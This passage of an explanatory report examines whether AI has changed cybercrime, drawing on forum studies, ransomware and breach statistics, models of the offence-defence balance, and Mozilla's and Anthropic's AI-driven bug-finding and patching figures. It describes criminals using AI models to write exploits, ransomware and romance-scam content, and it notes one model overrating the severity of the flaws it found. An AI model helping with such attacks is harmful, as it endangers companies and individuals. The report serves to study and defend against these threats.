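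The third reason is that much of the work in cybercrime isn't technical. Criminals have to run servers, deal with customers, replace banned accounts and cash out, which means turning stolen data or funds into money they can safely spend. In the earlier break-even example, a free exploit added little profit when collecting each payment still took somebody's time.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of the dark-web forum Dread, supports this. It covers 373,024 posts and comments made up to January 2026 in nine communities concerned with fraud. Only 1,102 mentioned AI, and 682 of those were in the hacking community. The bank fraud and money laundering communities had eight between them. They are much smaller, but at the hacking community's rate they would have had more than 180.

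Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage of fraud. Sundriyal and colleagues take this as a sign that cashing out is complicated enough for people to need a lot of help. The count covers only what people discussed on Dread, so it would not include a launderer who used a chatbot every day but never mentioned it there.

### Bots, blogs and romance scams

Hughes and colleagues did find that AI had changed schemes that were already heavily automated and earned very little from each attempt. Forum members used AI to fill websites with articles to earn advertising money, and to make fake social media accounts behave more like people. Romance scammers used it to write messages, fake photographs and clone voices. Some sellers offered fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. The researchers consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than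 AI's effect on hacking.

AI also damaged some of these businesses. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and romance scammers complained that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead. Many responded by automating more to offset earning less per victim. Much of the work still needed a person to edit the text or keep accounts from being banned.

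Fraud losses can still be large. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. That equals about 5% of the $16.6 billion Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. The FBI figures can include only frauds in which somebody suspected AI.

### Vibercrime and the stand-alone complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In *vibercrime*, the smaller change, criminals gradually adopt AI for coding and simple automation. Skilled people get somewhat more done, and more beginners may join in, selling shoddy tools they don't understand. Cybercrime stays organised much as it is now.

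The larger change is the *stand-alone complex*, a name taken from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, somebody packages AI agents that do most of a criminal group's work as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that one person can run. People would still have to maintain the system and fight off competitors, but the change would be as great as the earlier shift from selling hacking tools to renting out criminal services.

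The researchers saw modest signs of both. They later added posts up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 threads from the enlarged collection. From January, forum members had adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, just as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced that they had finished software with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Agents mostly handled dull administration and ran bots. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026.

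They concede that successful criminals may keep quiet and that open forums reveal little about closed groups. But they argue that if AI gave hackers a real advantage, somebody would be selling tools or guides for using it. Their evidence weakens this argument. When forum members asked for AI-driven bots, others usually told them to use a legitimate company's agent, and no market developed because there was nothing to sell. Someone who can get an exploit by asking Claude Code doesn't need to buy a guide.

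### More ransomware victims, but no more money

If AI had greatly increased serious attacks, the increase should eventually show up in national or worldwide totals. Ransomware is the easiest crime to count because gangs publish victims' names on "leak sites" to pressure them to pay. GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025) counted 1,576 victims in that quarter, up from 1,048 a year earlier. The total for 2025 was a record 7,515, up 58%, according to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*.

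Growth then slowed. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 victims in the first three months of 2026, fewer than in at least one earlier first quarter. This slowdown is surprising if agents caused the surge, because they became much better at hacking in early 2026.

Some of the surge has other explanations. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang used a single vulnerability to carry out a record number of attacks in July and August 2025. The Qilin gang got into a group of South Korean finance companies through their IT provider and listed 28 of them as victims, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025). Police also broke up LockBit, a major gang, in February 2024, which may have made that year's total unusually low.

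The counts also rely on criminals telling the truth. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) warns that leak sites may include duplicates and old victims. The counts can also rise when fewer victims pay. If a gang lists only victims who refuse to pay, and the share who pay falls from 35% to 25%, its list grows by 15% (75 ÷ 65) even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Fewer victims have been paying. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated ransom payments at $820 million in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* adds that the 2025 figure may pass $900 million, since Chainalysis raised its 2024 estimate from an initial $813 million. Claimed attacks rose 50%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Gangs therefore earned about 39% less per claimed attack, or about a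 third less if the 2025 total reaches $900 million.

This is roughly what we would expect if attacks had become cheaper but ransoms had not become easier to collect. It could equally have happened because victims learned that paying does them little good. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that LockBit had kept data it promised to delete. Among Coveware's clients whose data was stolen but not locked, 15% paid in the second quarter of 2026. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 19%, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Theft without locking is also becoming more common. In Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026), the share of extortion cases in which attackers locked files fell to 78% in 2025, from around 90% or more before.

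The size of a typical ransom payment is a poor guide, because it depends on whose victims one counts. The American telecoms company Verizon also covers ransoms in its yearly study of breaches, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

| Source | Period | Median payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2025 | nearly $60,000 | up 368% |
| Verizon | year to late 2025 | $139,875 | down 7% |
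| Coveware | second quarter of 2026 | $150,000 | down 50% in a quarter |

The average payment Coveware reported, unlike the median, rose 176% that quarter to $1.88 million. This was mainly because a group extorted law firms by phoning their staff and sometimes walking into their offices disguised as IT workers.

Of the available figures, the falling price of access to a company's network looks most like an effect of hacking skill becoming easier to get. The Record, a security news site, reports that the price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, while the people who sell access still earned about $14 million a year. If both figures are right, they now sell about three times as many break-ins. The drop in price is attributed partly to AI and partly to a glut of passwords collected by malicious software on infected computers.

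Ransom totals also measure criminals' income rather than victims' losses. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that the average cost of recovering from ransomware, excluding any ransom, rose 11% to $1.7 million. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) put the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12%, and reported a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks. Both reports rely on surveys, and a company often can't tell whether its attacker used AI. IBM attributes the higher cost to detection, escalation and lost business, which can follow any breach.

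### How attackers got in

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from about November 2024 to late 2025. In 31% of them, up from 20% in the previous report, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time. The share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%.

Some of the coverage credited AI with more than Verizon had measured. The 31% covers every breach that exploited a vulnerability, whether or not the attacker used AI, but Devdiscourse's headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, treats them all as involving AI. Verizon's researchers attributed the increase more to companies falling behind on patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The median company had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to fix than the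 year before.

It isn't clear that the increase continued. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the online summary of the same survey of 2,158 ransomware victims, reports that email overtook exploited vulnerabilities as the most common cause. Coveware also saw less exploitation in the second quarter of 2026. However, both looked only at extortion, while Verizon included every kind of breach.

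Verizon's findings on AI resemble those from the forums. In its data, less than 2.5% of AI-assisted work on malware involved techniques that were rare in existing malware. Verizon called AI's effect mainly "operational", meaning that AI automated familiar methods, and warned that this judgement might already be out of date. Some of Verizon's evidence came from the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied at Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent of the AI companies' evidence.

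### How the forums and the case reports fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different people and periods. Hughes and colleagues mostly read posts from before 2026, and Verizon's data end in 2025, but the campaigns by ShinyHunters affiliates and Vapor Panda became public in September 2026 or later. State spies and closed gangs have little reason to discuss their work on an open forum, while AI companies choose cases to report because they are unusual.

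The two kinds of evidence overlap in at least one case. The British ransomware seller whom Anthropic described in August 2025 was advertising on criminal forums during the period that Hughes and colleagues studied. They found no serious malware for sale that had a language model built into it, but this seller's product wouldn't have counted, because Claude had only helped to write it. An advertisement for it need not have mentioned AI, so a forum reader could easily miss somebody who had used AI to overcome the kind of skill barrier the researchers were asking about.

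Such people might not show up in the totals either. If AI agents had been responsible for 300 of the ransomware victims listed in 2025, that would be serious for those organisations, but it would be only 4% of the year's total, and nobody could detect it within a 58% rise that also had several other causes. Totals also depend on what defenders do. If AI made attacks more common but also helped companies stop more of them, the number of victims might hardly change.

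It is harder to explain why forum beginners were still struggling in mid-2026, even though RAND's agent had solved all its practice challenges with almost no expert guidance. Restrictions on the models may be part of the reason. Money may be too, since many forum members kept reaching their usage limits and so were looking for cheap accounts. Some had finished their software but couldn't sell it, and better hacking wouldn't solve that problem.

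The evidence up to mid-2026 fits vibercrime better for most criminals on open forums, though a few capable groups have moved some way towards the stand-alone complex. Whether their methods are now spreading is still unknown, because the best totals end too early to show it.

### Data that could settle it

Verizon's next report should help answer this question, since it will probably cover the year to late 2026. A further rise in exploited vulnerabilities would be better evidence of AI's effect if it also occurred among companies that had not become slower at patching. If gangs start using AI agents to negotiate with victims and collect payments, total payments should rise along with the number of victims. If the number of victims rises but payments stay flat, that would suggest that the difficulty of cashing out still limits criminals.

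The strongest test would be what happens to small companies. In *Who Pays?*, an article for the think tank CSIS, Surnow predicts that small and foreign firms may suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks. Coveware's cases don't show this yet. Companies with 11 to 100 employees made up 18% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and the median size of victims rose by half from the previous quarter, to 750 employees. But a company the size of Tarn Cycles may never hire a specialist negotiator, so it could be attacked without appearing in Coveware's figures.

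Insurers are better placed to find out, because they know how many companies they cover, including those that nobody attacked. Arete (2026), which responds to incidents for insurers and their customers, reported that the median ransom demand fell in the first quarter of 2026 while the median payment rose, but those amounts don't measure how often companies are attacked. Yearly claims per thousand policies, broken down by company size, would be more useful. If cheaper attacks are reaching companies that a shortage of attackers used to protect, the claim rate should rise faster among firms with thirty employees than among those with thirty thousand.

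AI companies could help by publishing results for a random sample of the accounts they ban, chosen the same way every year, alongside the notable cases. Hughes and colleagues suggest interviewing forum members and studying other places members may have moved to, such as social media. Interviewers could ask ransomware sellers who wrote the code, since advertisements don't include this.

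## Why is defence harder than attack, and does AI make it harder still?

More attacks don't necessarily cause more damage, because defenders can use AI too. Software makers can search their own code for flaws with the same models that criminals use, and companies can use agents to monitor their networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side benefits more. Long before language models, an attacker needed only one open flaw while a defender had to close them all, and for this reason many people in security expect attackers to benefit more.

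### One flaw or all of them

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson put numbers on this argument. He imagined a program like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which would turn up once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop Paddy, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

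After a year, Paddy, the attacker, can expect to have found one bug (1,000 hours × 1,000,000 bugs ÷ 1,000,000,000). Anderson wrote that Brian, the defender, would have found 100,000 by then, giving him a 10% chance of knowing about Paddy's bug. The same calculation actually gives Brian 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which strengthens Anderson's argument. Brian almost certainly misses Paddy's bug despite testing for 10,000 times as many hours.

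This happens because, in Anderson's words, "different testers find different bugs". If only one bug in a hundred affects security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but that still takes far less effort than Brian's work. Brian does better by removing a whole class of bugs with a single change, or by making the part that needs protecting so small that testers can find everything wrong with it. Anderson didn't expect software companies to shrink that part soon, because doing so would make life harder for the developers they want to attract.

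Tarn's administrator has to deal with the shop software, the open folder and the reused password, and an attacker needs only one of them.

### When both sides search harder

The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance itself changes as both sides spend more. For zero-days, their model comes down to this:

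zero-days the attacker can expect = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

When attackers and defenders both search more for flaws, the extra searching helps attackers at first and defenders later. The two sides mostly find different flaws while they search only a little, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds, but once both have searched a lot, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker could find. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because an invader can go around it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much.

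For illustration, suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *x*. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is *x*(1 − *x*). The chance that this happens with at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))²⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker has found | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
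|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When attacker and defender each find 90% of a program's flaws, the defender is no safer than when each finds 10%. The attacker's chance of finding a flaw the defender missed doesn't fall below half until both sides find about 96.5%. Larger programs are even harder to secure. In a program with 200 flaws, that chance is still 86% when both sides find 99%.

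The example assumes that both sides are equally good at searching. If the defender finds 99% of the flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one the defender missed. If the defender finds only a tenth, the attacker is practically certain to find one. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, add that defenders benefit from heavy spending only if they actually spend the money, which many companies don't.

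The example also assumes that the set of flaws is fixed. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing as suppliers release updates and new employees arrive, and that repairs can introduce new flaws. Suppose both sides have a 99% chance of finding each of the 20 old flaws, and then an update adds two more, which each side has a 50% chance of finding. The attacker's overall chance rises from 18% to 54%. The example also assumes that the defender repairs every flaw immediately after finding it, whereas Tarn takes six weeks to install a patch.

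*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a stream of new arrivals rather than a fixed set. In one of its illustrative calculations, AI quadruples both the rate at which flaws appear and the rate at which attackers exploit them. The expected number of open flaws then rises substantially if the defenders have no AI of their own.

### Do both sides find the same flaws?

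Anderson's argument and the 20-flaw example both depend on attackers and defenders finding different flaws. This seems to have been roughly true among human researchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a claim that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and say the best study available in 2019 supported it, though not conclusively.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggest that attackers and defenders might find the same flaws more often if both use automated tools, which would help defenders. Suppose each side finds half of the 20 flaws, but the defender finds 90% of those the attacker finds because both use similar models. The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed falls from 99.7% to 64%. Garfinkel and Dafoe couldn't say whether this would outweigh the early advantage that attackers get from searching more, so they called the short-term effect of automation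 ambiguous.

How much overlap to expect depends on whether a model eventually runs out of flaws to find. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a defender has to use more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. "Proof of work" is a term from cryptocurrencies in which whoever does the most computing is most likely to win. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, disagreed, arguing that repeated runs of a model eventually exhaust the paths it can take through a piece of code, after which the limit is the model's intelligence.

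Breunig cited AISI's network simulation, in which models kept getting further as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens. But moving through a network is a different task from searching the same program repeatedly, so this doesn't refute Sanfilippo. If Sanfilippo is right, a defender whose model is as good as the attacker's can eventually find whatever the attacker could, but a defender with a worse model can't make up for it by spending more.

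Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version. Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a later version. The two searches may have differed in effort, but Opus evidently missed many flaws that a better model could find.

Mozilla is optimistic that AI favours defenders. Attackers used to benefit because they could devote months of expert work to finding a single bug that tools missed. Mythos Preview removes that advantage by finding every kind of flaw that people can, and Mozilla has seen no bug from it that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla concludes that the "defects are finite". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users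 quickly.

The jump from 22 to 271 is also a reason for doubt, since a later model might find many flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Mozilla warns that AI could help write software too complicated for people to understand, and bugs might then get harder to find at the same rate as the tools improve. Firefox is also unusually well staffed, and the maker of Tarn's web shop software probably has no comparable security team.

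*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms that received early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

When a defender finds twice as many flaws as before, the benefit is hard to judge without knowing how many remain. In the 20-flaw example, if the attacker finds 10% of the flaws, raising the defender's share from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of finding one the defender missed only from 85% to 81%. Raising the defender's share from 49% to 98% lowers that chance from 65% to 4%.

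Mosk's results on outside researchers, who are rewarded for finding flaws, may be more informative. These researchers reported about half as many flaws as before in the code of the firms with access. They search from outside, much as attackers do, so the firms may have been finding the same flaws first. But the researchers also reported more flaws in other companies' code, so some may have moved to code where flaws were easier to find, as criminals could too.

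### The intruder has to stay hidden

Once an attacker is inside, the one-flaw argument partly works in reverse. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) points out that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding. An intruder who touches more machines leaves more signs. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

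A clumsier agent, with an 80% chance of escaping notice at each step, would stay hidden throughout only 11% of its attacks. In March 2026 the NCSC described attacks by the models of the time as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Models have improved a lot since then, but in November Google's analyst still described autonomous attacks as conspicuous.

The 35% figure assumes that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose half of all companies have no monitoring and the other half have a one-in-five chance of noticing each step. On average, a step still has a 90% chance of escaping notice. But all attacks on the unmonitored companies and 11% of attacks on the others go unnoticed, which is 55% of all attacks. Bejtlich points out that detection depends on how much of the network the defender can see, and that security teams often don't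 own the computers they are supposed to watch. AISI's exercise on its own research platform suggests that buying a basic alerting product may not solve this problem.

A 35% chance of success is still good enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but not for a spy who has to stay inside one particular ministry for a year. An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent theft, because the attacker may have copied the data by the ninth step.

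Defenders can also arrange their systems so that one flaw isn't enough for an attacker to succeed. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the one-flaw argument because it makes defence sound like just removing flaws. Separating parts of a system forces an attacker to combine several flaws, and storing passwords in scrambled form makes them less useful to a thief. Firefox runs each website in its own sealed-off process, so an attacker normally needs one bug in the code that displays pages and another to escape the process.

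Adding a second layer of defence helps more when both layers have few flaws. If an attacker has an 85% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of two independent layers, the second layer lowers the chance of getting through only from 85% to 72%. If the chance for each layer is 18%, the second layer lowers it from 18% to 3%. AI that helps defenders find most of the flaws in each layer would therefore make layering much more effective.

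### Organisations and their goals

Defenders know, or can find out, more about their own systems than attackers do. They can read their own source code, list every machine, decide who may connect to what, and test everything without having to hide. They can also share what they learn about attacks with other defenders. AI reduces one of these advantages. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that models can turn finished programs back into readable code, so keeping the source private protects less than it used to. An attacker still can't read Tarn's staff list or network settings before getting in.

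Whether a company uses these advantages depends on how it is run. Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argues that cyberspace as a whole favours neither side. The balance exists only for a particular operation between particular opponents, and it depends on the technology, what each side wants and how well each is organised. Slayton proposes comparing the attackers' gains minus their costs with the defenders' gains minus theirs.

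The main example is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment machines. According to Slayton's short version of the argument, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Besides breaking into computers, the attackers had to learn how engineers ran the machines, which people mostly knew from experience and hadn't stored on any computer.

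This is little comfort to Tarn, because copying customer records is a far simpler goal than wrecking a centrifuge. Slayton thinks attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals are usually simple and defenders are badly managed. Tarn's open folder and reused password are examples of bad management, and so was the security at Uber.

Slayton also found that skilled labour made up most of the costs on both sides of Stuxnet. AI makes some of that labour cheaper, so the cost comparison might be different now. But AI doesn't supply unwritten knowledge about a particular plant. Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but an agent can complete a simulation only if it can learn the facts the simulation depends on. A model can warn defenders about an open folder, but someone at Tarn still has to act on the warning.

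### The cost of checking everything

Older security tools cost almost nothing to run once written, so defenders could use them on every machine. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, argues that the most capable AI is different because every additional search costs money. Defenders would have to pay to search everything they own, while an attacker could choose to search only a small part. The report says that AI has so far helped defenders slightly more than attackers, but that this difference in cost could shift the balance.

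Suppose a company has 1,000 components, such as programs, machines and accounts, and a thorough AI check costs $100 for each. Checking them all costs $100,000. An attacker who doesn't know where the flaws are can check components in random order until one turns out to be vulnerable. If there are *k* vulnerable components, the attacker will on average check

(1,000 + 1) ÷ (*k* + 1)

of them before finding one. With ten vulnerable components, that is 91 checks, or $9,100, about a eleventh of what the defender pays. With a single vulnerable component, it is about 500 checks, or $50,000. With none, the attacker spends $100,000 and gets nothing.

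CNAS is right that attackers can succeed while checking less than defenders, but this advantage shrinks as the defender removes flaws. It would be larger if attackers could tell from outside which components were weak. The calculation leaves out that an attacker can give up and try another company, while the defender has to keep checking as the system changes.

CNAS notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. A tenfold fall would cut the defender's bill to $10,000 and the attacker's to $910. The ratio would stay the same, but more defenders could afford to check everything. That may be little help if attackers always use the newest models, which have stayed expensive. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* puts the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. A small model would bring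 the $100,000 check down to $4,000, but if Sanfilippo is right, it would miss flaws that a better model could find.

Sharing the cost helps defenders more. If the maker of Tarn's web shop software spent $100,000 checking it, that would come to $200 for each of the 500 companies that use it. Breunig makes the same case for open-source software, where companies that depend on a program could together buy more checking than any could afford alone. But a flaw in shared software gives an attacker more victims, so attackers will also spend more to find one. Nobody else will check Tarn's own folders and passwords, but these are much quicker to check than a program.

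CNAS's argument therefore seems strongest for large organisations with a lot of their own software, especially old software that nobody else uses. It is weaker for small companies that buy nearly everything from suppliers, as long as those suppliers do the checking.

### False alarms

Each false alarm takes up a defender's time, while a false lead mostly just uses up some of an attacker's tokens. Happe and colleagues think this is one reason AI favours attackers in the short term. Their example is cURL, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. About 15% of the security reports sent to its maintainers used to be valid. In 2025, people sent in so many flaws made up by AI that the number of reports reached a record high and the valid share fell to 5%. The maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven.

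The project stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. AI reports then got much better, and the founder now describes "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". That weakens the argument about false alarms, although the maintainers are no less busy. Happe and colleagues also cite research on attackers who submit patches with hidden flaws, which found that defending costs about a thousand times as much as attacking. Automated checks caught only about 62% of these patches, so maintainers still have to review them.

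Network monitoring produces false alarms too. Suppose Tarn's systems record 10,000 events a day and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. That gives ten false alarms a day, or 70 a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly 12 of the administrator's 16 weekly hours.

An AI that dismissed nine out of ten false alarms would reduce this to a little over an hour. If it also mistakenly dismissed one real alarm in ten, the chance of escaping notice at each step of the ten-step attack would rise from 90% to 91%, and the chance of staying hidden throughout from 35% to 39%. For a company that can't read all its alarms anyway, the time saved is worth the added risk.

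Letting the AI act on alarms is riskier. CNAS warns that unreliable tools can disrupt a defender's business, and that attackers could trigger an automatic response to lock out legitimate users. If Tarn's system took the web shop offline whenever the AI didn't dismiss an alarm, false alarms alone would close the shop about once a day.

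## Can defenders fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. When a model flags a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it is real, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything and release a new version of the program. Everyone who runs the program then has to install that version. AI has made finding flaws far faster, but it has helped much less with the last steps.

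### What it took to fix Firefox

Mozilla's engineers had been trying out models on Firefox's code for a few years, but the early ones raised too many false alarms. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, agents changed this because they can check their own findings. An agent writes a test that should trigger the suspected bug, runs it, and discards the finding if nothing happens. Mozilla ran many agents at once, each searching one file, then removed duplicates and passed the remaining bugs to its engineers.

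Fixing the Firefox flaws took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, but 423 in April 2026. Of those, 271 were fixes in Firefox 150 for flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Outsiders had reported another 41 flaws, and Mozilla had found the other 111 itself, about two-thirds of them with Mythos Preview or other models.

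Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity. It bases its ratings on how the program fails and generally doesn't build exploits to check whether an attacker could use the bug. An attack on Firefox also usually needs more than one bug, so the rating doesn't mean Mythos Preview found 180 ways to take over someone's computer.

Mozilla's work in April shows that a well-staffed organisation can fix flaws at about seventeen times its earlier rate, at least for a month of what Mozilla calls "long days". Mozilla was also fixing its own code, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to accept the patches.

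Models can write patches too. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced the results of a contest for automated systems. The systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 61%, or about four-fifths of those they found. This was easier than fixing real flaws, because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were and could test each patch against them, and the patches didn't have to satisfy a maintainer responsible for the program.

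### Reported, confirmed and fixed

The proportion is much lower in Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Selected companies search their own code with Mythos Preview, while Anthropic searches open-source programs, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part. On 2 November they were:

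| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. The other 1,862 went through the security firms, which leaves more than 4,000 flaws that the firms had confirmed but nobody had reported. The maintainers already knew about some of these, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

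Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The share was even lower in May, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90 days that software makers usually get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was missing some fixes in its count, and maintainers were overloaded.

The first reason no longer explains much. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, 967 of the reported flaws (61%) would have remained unpatched more than five months later. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

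Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can include only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

Some of the unpatched reports were probably wrong or unimportant. The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they checked, but Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives reasons for caution. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The maintainers of cURL found that only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had reported was real. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, and its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these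 discrepancies against Anthropic's public records.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had already complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Even if only half of the 4,458 unpatched reports described real flaws, more than 2,200 known flaws in open-source programs had still not been fixed.

Companies that repair their own code seem to be much faster. Anthropic reported that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the difference partly to customers not having to go through volunteers. The total isn't fairly comparable with 23 a week, because it covers many companies and may include a lot of minor flaws.

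### The cost of an accepted fix

Pesoli and colleagues extend their formula for the cost of finding a real flaw to cover the repair as well:

cost per accepted fix = (generating reports + checking them + preparing repairs + triage) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

Triage here means the maintainers' own work of deciding how urgent a flaw is, reviewing the patch and releasing it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $2 each, an expert paid $100 an hour spends an hour checking each report, and 10% are genuine. Preparing, reviewing and releasing each patch costs another $1,000.

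| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Generating 1,000 reports | $2,000 |
| Checking 1,000 reports | $100,000 |
| Repairing 100 genuine flaws | $100,000 |
| Total | $202,000 |
| Cost per fix | $2,020 |

The model accounts for about 1% of the cost, so a free model would save only $20 per fix. Better accuracy would save far more per fix. If 94% of the reports were genuine, each fix would cost about $1,109 instead of $2,020, and nearly all of that would go to the repair. But defenders would then have 940 flaws to repair instead of 100, and the total bill would rise from $202,000 to just over $1 million.

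Thorough searches with the best models cost more than $2 per report. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a search with Mythos Preview that produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues take that to mean between 24 and 48 findings, at a cost of at most $417 to $833 each. At $833 per genuine flaw, the model's share of the cost in the example would rise to about 29%.

They also estimate the cost of checking the 112 reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla from an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. If each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. The times and hourly rates are assumptions rather than figures from Mozilla's accounts, but they suggest that checking can cost as much as searching, even when the search uses an expensive model.

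### The work that volunteers inherit

The formula adds up costs that fall on different people. If somebody sends all 1,000 unchecked reports in the example to a volunteer project, the sender has spent $2,000 and the volunteers face $200,000 worth of work. At $100 an hour, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. A volunteer who gives the project five hours a week would need almost eight years.

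Pesoli and colleagues write that to fix a flaw, a maintainer may have to work out how an unfamiliar part of the program behaves, find which versions are affected, reproduce the flaw, judge what else a patch might change, and coordinate the release. A false report can take much of the same work before the maintainer knows it is false. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are severely short of capacity, and some have asked it to report flaws more slowly.

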